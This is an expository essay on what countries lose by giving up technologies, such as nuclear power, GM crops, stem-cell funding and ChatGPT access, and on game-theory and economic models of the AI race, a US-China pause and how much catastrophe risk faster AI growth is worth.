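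In their 2020 working paper, the economists estimated that nuclear output in the years up to 2017 was 53 terawatt-hours a year lower than it would have been, a fall of 38 percent. Plants burning hard coal produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more and gas plants 8.3 more. Wholesale electricity prices rose by about 4 percent. The economists put the total cost at $12 billion a year, which they later revised down. Of the $12 billion, $8.7 billion was the value they placed on more than 1,100 extra deaths a year, and $1.8 billion was the damage from carbon emissions. That leaves roughly $1.5 billion for the extra cost of generating or importing the power.

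The estimate of deaths is uncertain. When the economists used readings from pollution monitors near the power stations instead of the emissions the stations had reported, the estimated cost of the deaths fell by half to $4.3 billion. They also had to guess how much wind and solar power Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors, and they tested that guess by assuming it would have built considerably less.

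Germany's output was about €3 trillion a year at the time, so even €8 billion was less than 0.3 percent of it. National output figures also miss most of this loss, because they don't subtract the value of lives cut short. In return, Germany eliminated the risk of an accident at the closed reactors. The working paper cites an estimate that Fukushima will cost Japan between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. Even with the higher figure and the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost, the closures would pay for themselves only if they prevented an accident of that size about once every two centuries. Jarvis and his colleagues concluded that the costs exceeded the benefits unless one greatly overestimates the danger.

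Only a minority of the lost production moved abroad. Net imports rose by about 10 terawatt-hours a year, but Germany remained a net exporter throughout the period, so the change was mostly a fall in exports. The loss had not gone away by 2019, according to emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary by the same economists. It should shrink as Germany replaces coal with wind and solar power, because a reactor would then displace less coal. The economists did not measure the loss of an industry that could build and run reactors, which would matter if Germany decided to return to nuclear power.

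A country can stop producing something and go on using it, as the European Union has largely done with genetically modified crops. Farmers in the EU grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But European livestock eat millions of tonnes of imported soya every year, most of it genetically modified.

Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014). On average, the crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and reduced pesticide use by 37 percent. European farmers would probably gain less, because the benefits were larger in developing countries. Farming is also less than 2 percent of the EU's economy, so even if modified crops raised the value of European farm output by a tenth, the EU's total output would rise by less than 0.2 percent.

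Some research left Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and would stop developing modified crops meant only for European farmers. It blamed a lack of public acceptance in much of Europe. The restrictions on growing modified crops have lasted, so farmers have not recovered whatever they lost. European consumers lost less, because they could eat meat from animals raised on American and Brazilian soya.

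### Giving up research

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists obtain these cells by destroying embryos. Federal grants could pay for work on existing cell lines (populations of cells kept growing in the laboratory), but not for creating or studying new ones. Companies, private donors and states could still fund any of this research.

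Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They counted how often American and foreign scientists cited 16 important early papers on these cells. But the American share of science was shrinking in many fields, so American citations might have fallen even without Bush's policy. The economists therefore made the same count for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. They attributed the difference between the two fields to the policy and the uncertainty that preceded it.

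American work that built on the early stem-cell papers fell by about 59 percent in 2002 and 2003, relative to foreign work and to the trend in RNA interference. From 2004 to 2007 it was 29 percent lower, and by 2007 there was no statistically clear difference. Scientists at the leading universities recovered almost completely. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it from donors by 2006. Its researchers had to keep this work physically separate from anything federally funded. Scientists at less wealthy universities recovered more slowly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues declined only in 2001.

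Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research in the field. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Americans contributed to 34 percent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem-cell research.

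The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 of the papers that Vakili and colleagues counted appeared in the first five years, so a steep early fall in American work would hardly change the decade's average. Both groups found that American research lagged at first and then recovered. Neither measured how many treatments this lag delayed or how the delays affected patients.

Some of the work moved abroad, and some moved to states such as California and Massachusetts, which began funding the research themselves. Publications grew in those states and declined in states that offered no money. Vakili and colleagues also found that almost 30 percent of American papers on these cells had a foreign co-author, most often from a country with permissive rules. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given their countries an opportunity.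 By the time President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009, American scientists had mostly caught up.

Countries with stricter rules did worse than the United States. Vakili and colleagues compared it with ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, where law or custom constrained the research itself. The ten countries produced 25 percent of the papers on RNA interference but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Their scientists could not get around the limits by finding a private donor. The American case therefore shows how little a country may lose by withdrawing one source of money from a popular field, and it probably understates what a ban would cost.

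### Giving up use

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because Italians lost access suddenly while their neighbours kept it, economists could compare the two groups.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) first reported a large loss from Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The study covered more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. On the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to publish a new version of a program. Publication then returned to normal. But new versions are rare, and broader measures of these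 programmers' output showed no clear change.

The economists replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and reaches a quite different conclusion. During the ban, experienced programmers in Italy did slightly less routine work, such as fixing errors, but their overall output did not clearly change. Less experienced programmers became more productive. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes.

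Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52 percent of programming questions incorrectly and readers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. An experienced programmer would notice more of these errors and could use the chatbot for simple jobs.

This ban is weak evidence about national growth. The later paper compares only four working days with the same four days a week earlier. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available, and many Italians got round the block with software that hides a user's location. Italy therefore lost very little, and only briefly. Programmers relied on AI much less in 2023 than they do now, and many businesses would have to reorganise their work if they lost access to it. A ban today would probably cost far more, even if some beginners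 still learned faster without AI.

### What AI adds to national growth

Forecasts of how much AI will add to growth differ about twentyfold. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 points a year. In 2023, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could add just under 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years after most firms had adopted it.

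If output would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, a country that went without AI for ten years would end up about 0.7 percent poorer by Acemoglu's estimate and nearly 14 percent by Goldman Sachs's. The two measures of productivity are not quite the same, but most of the gap comes from how much work the forecasters expect AI to do. Acemoglu assumed that firms could profitably hand over about a twentieth of all work to AI within the decade, while Goldman Sachs thought AI could eventually do about a quarter.

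AI systems have become much more capable since both forecasts, which makes Acemoglu's assumption look too low. But growth depends on how widely firms use a technology, and Comin and Mestieri's work on earlier inventions suggests that widespread use can come long after a technology arrives. Neither forecast allows for AI speeding up research in every other field, the possibility Kurzweil cared about most. If AI raised growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year, a country without it would have less than half the output of its neighbours after ten years. This scenario is a guess, since no economy as rich as the United States has grown that fast for a decade.

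All these figures describe the loss from not using AI. A country that stopped training frontier models could keep using those its firms already had, or pay for foreign ones, as most countries do today. It would mainly lose the profits and wages of its AI developers, along with some of the tax they pay. For the United States, that loss would currently be small. Anthropic's revenue was about 0.1 percent of American output in the first half of 2026. Building data centres also counts towards output, and stopping suddenly could cause a recession even if AI users noticed no difference.

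The cost would rise if foreign developers charged more once they had less competition, or kept their best models for firms in their own countries. It would also rise if engineers took their knowledge abroad, just as some crop research left Europe. So a country with several leading AI developers has more to lose by stopping than one that has always bought its models from abroad.

### Military dependence

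Growth figures count a tractor and a missile as equal output if they cost the same. A country that gives up a technology with military uses can therefore be almost as rich as before but much less able to defend itself. It can buy weapons from abroad, but the seller may refuse during a war, or may be the enemy. Max More had this relative loss in mind when he compared relinquishment to disarmament.

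How much a country loses depends on the technology. When the United States gave up biological weapons, it kept other weapons that could deter an attack. Germany's reactors produced electricity, and closing them did little to weaken its army. The loss from giving up advanced AI is harder to judge, because the same model can help write business software and find weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

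A country that relied on foreign AI could reduce the danger by keeping copies of open-weight models, which no supplier can take back. If such models are only about four months behind the best ones, the country could use them for most civilian work with little loss. The gap might matter more in a conflict. The country would also need its own computers to run the models, and its copies would slowly become outdated if foreign developers stopped releasing new ones.

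Such dependence ended badly for Japan in the nineteenth century. Its rulers had kept out most foreigners for more than two centuries when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steam warships in 1853. Japan had no navy that could resist him, and the next year it signed a treaty opening two ports to American ships. The shogunate, the military government that had ruled since 1603, fell within fifteen years, partly because its opponents blamed it for giving in to foreigners.

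Of the cases here, Japan's comes closest to Kurzweil's "suicide", but it was the government that collapsed, and the economy recovered. Japan's new rulers imported railways, factories and warships, and in 1905 the country defeated Russia in a war. The shogunate had also given up much more than one technology, since it had restricted trade and contact with nearly everyone abroad. "Suicide" does not fit Germany, Italy, the United States or the EU, whose measured losses were small or temporary. All of them could still trade, and each had a substitute for what it gave up. A country that refused to use a technology as widely useful as electricity, while an armed rival adopted it, could rely on neither trade nor a substitute to protect it.

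## Why do rivals keep going when they would rather slow down?

Two rivals can both prefer a slower pace and still race, because whichever slows alone falls behind. Some people at the leading AI developers describe their position this way. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved safety well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own.

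Whether they are right depends on what each side gains by racing alone, how long a lead lasts and how dangerous the race is. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a way to examine these conditions one at a time.

### A race that neither side wants

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for each rival.

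| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A 8, B 8 | A 1, B 10 |
| A races | A 10, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

If B slows, A gets 10 by racing and only 8 by slowing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and only 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if both slowed.

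A has two motives for racing: the temptation to gain 2 by overtaking a rival that has slowed, and the fear of losing 3 by slowing while B races. A promise from B to slow down would ease the fear, but A would still race because of the temptation.

### Repeated choices and permanent leads

AI developers make this choice again with every new model, so a rival can punish a broken promise. Suppose A and B each slow down as long as the other does, but if one races, the other races in every later round. If A breaks the agreement, it gains 2 in the first round but then gets 4 instead of 8 in each round that follows.

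How much those later losses matter depends on A's discount factor, *d*, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. It is low if A is impatient or expects the contest to end soon. A loss of 4 in every later round is worth 4*d* + 4*d*² + 4*d*³ and so on, which adds up to 4*d*/(1 − *d*). A keeps the agreement if this is at least as large as the gain of 2:

4*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which means *d* ≥ 1/3

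Only a very impatient rival would fail this test. But A must also expect B to notice quickly if A races. If A could race for two rounds before B responded, *d* would have to be at least 0.58. The contest must also have no known last round. Neither rival could punish the other for racing in the last round, so both would race then. Restraint in the round before would then gain them nothing, so they would race in that round too, and so on back to the first.

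Repetition also fails to sustain restraint if a single lead is permanent. Suppose that after racing alone for one round, A gets 10 in every later round and B gets 1, whatever B does. B can no longer punish A, and A gets more than 8 in every round. Patience then gives A more reason to race, because a more patient A puts a higher value on the lead.

A lead might also become permanent only with some probability *q*. If it does not, both rivals race from then on and get 4 each. Under these assumptions, the agreement holds only if *d* is at least 1/(3(1 − *q*)). If *q* is one half, *d* must be at least two-thirds. If *q* is two-thirds or more, no amount of patience is enough to sustain the agreement.

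AI leads have been short so far, which suggests that rivals face repeated bargaining rather than a single all-or-nothing choice. People who expect a permanent lead usually think that AI will soon speed up its own development enough for the leader to pull away. If they are right, the short leads of recent years are a poor guide to how long future leads will last.

### When racing can ruin both

Now suppose racing can cause a disaster that leaves both rivals with nothing. The chance of disaster is 30 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. A lone racer now gets the payoff of 10 only 70 percent of the time, so racing alone is worth 7 on average. The table shows the other payoffs adjusted in the same way.

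| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A 8, B 8 | A 0.7, B 7 |
| A races | A 7, B 0.7 | A 2.4, B 2.4 |

If B slows, A now does better by slowing too, because 8 is more than 7. If B races, A still does better by racing, because 2.4 is more than 0.7. The danger means that neither rival gains by racing while the other slows, but each may still race for fear that the other will. Both would keep an agreement to slow down if they trusted each other to keep it, so the problem is now one of trust.

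A has to be fairly confident that B will slow before slowing is its better choice. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 7*p* + 2.4(1 − *p*), so slowing is better only if *p* is above 63 percent. At 60 percent, A should race, even though a joint slowdown is worth more than three times as much to it as a joint race.

The rivals must also agree about the danger. If B believes that racing alone carries only a 10 percent risk, it values racing alone at 9 and will race even if it trusts A completely. Once A knows this, A should race too, however worried it is. A government that takes the danger seriously may therefore have to persuade its rival before it can slow down safely.

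### How much safety rivals give up

Real developers can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

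A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. With *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Each team is less careful when it has more rivals, because its carelessness causes a disaster only if it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field.

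The table shows the chance of disaster according to their formulas when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every row of the table. More information also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead at an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team could gain by dropping its own precautions and winning.

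When two teams know each other's capability as well as their own, halving the enmity between them reduces the chance of disaster from 42 percent to 23 percent. The results on information and the number of teams have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, extra teams make a disaster slightly less likely, because a weak and reckless team rarely beats many others. And when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

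Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. If luck played a larger part, rivals that discovered they were far apart might both relax, and openness could make the race safer. So the model is a weak argument for secrecy, especially because rivals that know nothing about each other can hardly check an agreement. It does suggest a drawback of inspections, which might prove that a rival is keeping its word but also reveal that it is close behind.

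*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. It finds that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners in the hope of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

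On this account, attempts to hold back a hostile rival, such as American limits on selling advanced chips to China, may discourage it if they push it far behind but make it reckless if they keep it only slightly behind. Stafford and his colleagues also found that the benefit of making a technology safer can be partly or wholly lost, because states become more willing to deploy versions they had considered too risky.

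A leader might instead offer the laggard something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of leading are high, such a pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China could discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and doubted that they would be having the same discussions if China led by as much (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). A leader does have more to offer, but a pact also requires the laggard to accept staying behind.

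### Which game describes AI?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, worked out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a problem of trust. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting AGI first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents accidents, misuse or war.

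By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if what it gains by doing so is larger than the shared cost:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that coming first is worth 1,000 and coming second is worth 100. A country has a 50 percent chance of coming first if both move at the same pace, but only a 30 percent chance if its rival alone accelerates. Accelerating therefore raises its expected payoff by 180, before subtracting the shared cost. If that cost is below 180, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 180, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it too.

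Abraham and colleagues also modeled the race over many rounds. In each round AGI may arrive and end the game, and until then the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Suppose these returns are the payoffs in the first table, the shared cost is 20, and a country that accelerates faces the same permanent punishment as before. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, keeping an agreement is worth 622 and breaking it 589. At 20 percent, keeping it is worth 582 and breaking it 587, so the agreement fails. Two countries might therefore cooperate for years and then start racing when they come to believe AGI is near. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

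In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, is a problem of trust. Like advocates of racing, they assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Only a very sudden jump in ability would give such an advantage, and a system that improved so quickly would be especially hard to control. Even if its makers did control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is self-defeating, because the greater the military advantage, the more dangerous it is to race for it.

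They conclude that an agreement could work even if checks on it were far from perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if neither does, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which would make holding back always best and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do so. In the example above with a 30 percent risk of disaster, the figure was 63 percent. The two figures differ only because the examples use different invented payoffs, and nobody has measured the real ones.

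Katzke and Futerman also show how a cautious state could still decide to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. They respond that an agreement could lower the US estimate of the chance that China will build one. The case for restraint then depends on whether the two governments can reach an agreement.

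Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and ask how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. If the winner takes everything and two evenly matched rivals have a fairly clear idea of what superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas imply that both race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. Between these figures, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. If one state has a lead, restraint can also be one-sided.

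Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, so that evenly matched rivals could agree to pause. If one rival instead had a lead large enough to win 88 percent of the time when both follow the same policy, it would pause whatever the other did. The laggard would race, because its best chance of overtaking comes when the leader pauses. To persuade the laggard to pause, an agreement would have to offer it more than safety.

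Roussel and colleagues think states may be moving towards a pause, though they acknowledge that competition still dominates. They cite opinion polls, international summits and the creation of government safety institutes. These are signs of worry, but they don't show how much risk a government would accept to stay ahead. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

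### The argument that China will not pause

On 8 September 2026, Bessent rejected an American pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports that he spoke at a Breitbart News event, and that his remarks seemed aimed partly at Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

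Bessent made a forecast about China and a judgement about what losing would mean. If the forecast holds whatever the United States does, racing is the best reply in both tables above. But if China's choice depends on America's, the forecast may help make itself true, because a Chinese official who hears that the United States will never pause has the same reason to press on. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has made a matching argument. He said China was pursuing leadership in AI because it "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

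On the day Bessent spoke, American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from leading American models. This complicates his argument, because an American pause would also slow Chinese developers if they rely on this material to improve their own models. But they would still have whatever improvements they can develop themselves, so a long pause could let them overtake American developers.

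Other critics doubt that the two countries are in the race Bessent describes. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to neglect safety, whether or not anyone was racing. In a 2026 chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him with approval and add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from light regulation. Those companies may be right about China, but their interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

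### Is China racing for the same goal?

Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to build superintelligence before the United States. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the United States has consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But most of their evidence comes from other Western commentators, and a government racing in secret might look much the same in public.

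But in 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited this plan as a reason not to stop, according to Roussel and colleagues. The plan shows that at least one large Chinese company has declared the same goal as its American rivals. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese government, which could support the plan, tolerate it or restrict it later.

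Bessent's forecast could be right even if China has no plan to build superintelligence. Chinese companies want better AI for factories, phones and office work, and they would probably keep improving it while American developers paused. If they continued for long enough, they could take the lead without trying to win a race. His claim that nothing else would then matter depends on the stronger assumption that the lead would be decisive or permanent. If American companies could catch up again, the United States would suffer a relative loss, which countries often survive.

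The two governments have begun to talk. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The talks involve no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. They are therefore poor evidence of whether China would accept a limit, particularly since Trump has said he is reluctant to add restrictions himself.

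An American offer to pause only if China also paused would be a better test of Bessent's forecast. A refusal would support the forecast, and the United States would lose little because it would not have paused. If China accepted, each government would still need a way to verify that the other had paused.

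## What would the whole world lose by slowing down?

If every firm and country slowed down together, none would lose customers or power to a rival. The world would still lose the benefits that faster progress would have brought, including the cancer treatments that Kurzweil did not want to give up.

Researchers who weigh this loss against the danger of a catastrophe reach very different answers. Rapid growth justifies no more than a 2 percent risk of human extinction on some assumptions, but justifies a one-in-three risk on others. The answer depends mostly on how much people value money, longer lives and future generations, and on whether a delay would make the technology safer.

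### What a delay postpones

Suppose AI would add half a percentage point a year to the world's growth, as in the earlier example of a single country. If the whole world adopted it a year late, output would be about 0.5 percent lower in every later year. With world output well over $100 trillion a year, that is a loss of more than $500 billion a year. The world as a whole couldn't catch up by copying others, as a single country can. It could still make up some of the loss if chips kept improving during the delay, or if researchers developed ideas in the meantime that they could use as soon as it ended. If the delay never ended, the gap would keep growing.

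Lost income does the most harm to people who have little. Someone who lives on $3 a day and whose income grows by 4 percent a year will reach $6 a day in just under 18 years. If growth slows to 3 percent for the first five years, reaching $6 takes over a year longer. The economy might later catch up, but a child who left school to work in the meantime may never go back.

Deaths are the part of the loss that nobody can make up later. If a new treatment that would save a million lives a year arrives a year late, a million more people die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. AI would not have prevented all of these deaths, so only some would result from a delay. Bostrom expects AI that falls just short of human-level generality to reduce death rates slowly, since new medicines need long trials and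 then years to reach most of the world. Most of the deaths caused by a delay today would therefore come years from now, when the treatments would have been reaching patients.

### A break-even rule

Give a good outcome a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. If developers go ahead now, the chance of catastrophe is *p*, so the expected value is 1 − *p*. If they wait a year, a good outcome is worth only 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of its value that people lose by waiting. But the chance of catastrophe falls by some amount *r*. Waiting is better if

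(1 − *c*)(1 − *p* + *r*) > 1 − *p*, which means *r* > *c*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*)

If a year's delay loses 2 percent of the value of a good outcome and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile when it lowers that chance by more than about 1.8 percentage points. If the whole industry delayed for six weeks, as Anthropic did, the chance would have to fall by only about 0.2 points for the delay to be worthwhile.

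The required cut in risk gets smaller as the danger grows. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, a cut of 1 percentage point is enough, because the postponed good outcome had only a 50 percent chance of happening. If the chance is 1 percent, a year's delay cannot be worthwhile, since even removing the whole risk would gain less than the delay would lose. A year's delay can be worthwhile only if *p* is larger than *c*.

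*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the same considerations and concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk. Neither calculation shows how large *c* is or how much safety a year of waiting adds.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. He supposed that each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. He made up the figure for the risk. He chose the growth rate, which is five times the American average, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Some observers think AI could achieve that rate.

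Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. Running the AI for one more year permanently raises each person's consumption by 10 percent, but it also carries a 1 percent chance of losing a life worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 percent. The society should therefore continue. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a larger multiple of their consumption, and they should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches ten.

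How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function, a formula for how well off a person is at each level of consumption *x*:

*u*(*x*) = *ū* + *x*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*)

The constant *ū* is added so that life counts as better than death, and *γ* measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *x*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing never rises above a fixed ceiling, however rich the person becomes.

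| *γ* | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Jones gives the results for 1, 2 and 3, and his formula gives the row for 1.5. Economists usually work with values of 1 or more, so the whole table is within the normal range. The results are just as sensitive to the level of risk. If each year of use carries a 2 percent risk instead of 1 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent of consumption, which is more than the gain, so the society should switch the AI off immediately in every row.

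That last result holds for an average American. At a *γ* of 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 times annual consumption, so a 2 percent risk is equivalent to losing 5 percent of consumption, while the gain is still 10 percent. Jones concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to take the gamble. A joint halt that suits rich countries could therefore leave poor ones worse off, provided that the growth would have reached them.

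In a second model, Jones lets society take the whole risk at once and asks how large a risk it should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | *γ* near 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 5% | 2% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7% | 3% |
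| The same, and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7 percent risk. An average American's wellbeing is then 6 on Jones's scale and can never exceed 7, and ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the possible gain anyway. Longer life makes a much bigger difference, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as people get richer. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends more on medicine than on income.

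Jones assumes that waiting does not make AI safer, so his model does not test the main argument for a delay. He acknowledges this and writes that it may be best to wait until nobody can lower the risk further, then decide whether to accept what remains. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses for safety research and growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for taking a large risk. Houlden corrected an error in the code in 2025 and reported that some pause was best in the cases where the original results were wrong.

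### Paying for safety instead

A society can also spend money to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to address a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head.

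If the danger is spread over twenty years, Jones calculates that spending 5 percent of output a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the money reduces the danger. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1 percent a year was worthwhile, even without counting future generations. The one-year delay in the first example costs 0.5 percent of output a year, which would be reasonable if the delay improved safety as much as the spending would.

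The two approaches overlap, because paying for the research would mean diverting money from the AI race, according to Gilson (2026), who described the work for Stanford's business school. That would presumably slow the race too. But Jones's figures measure what safety is worth, and researchers may not be able to turn hundreds of billions of dollars a year into safety.

### Whose lives count?

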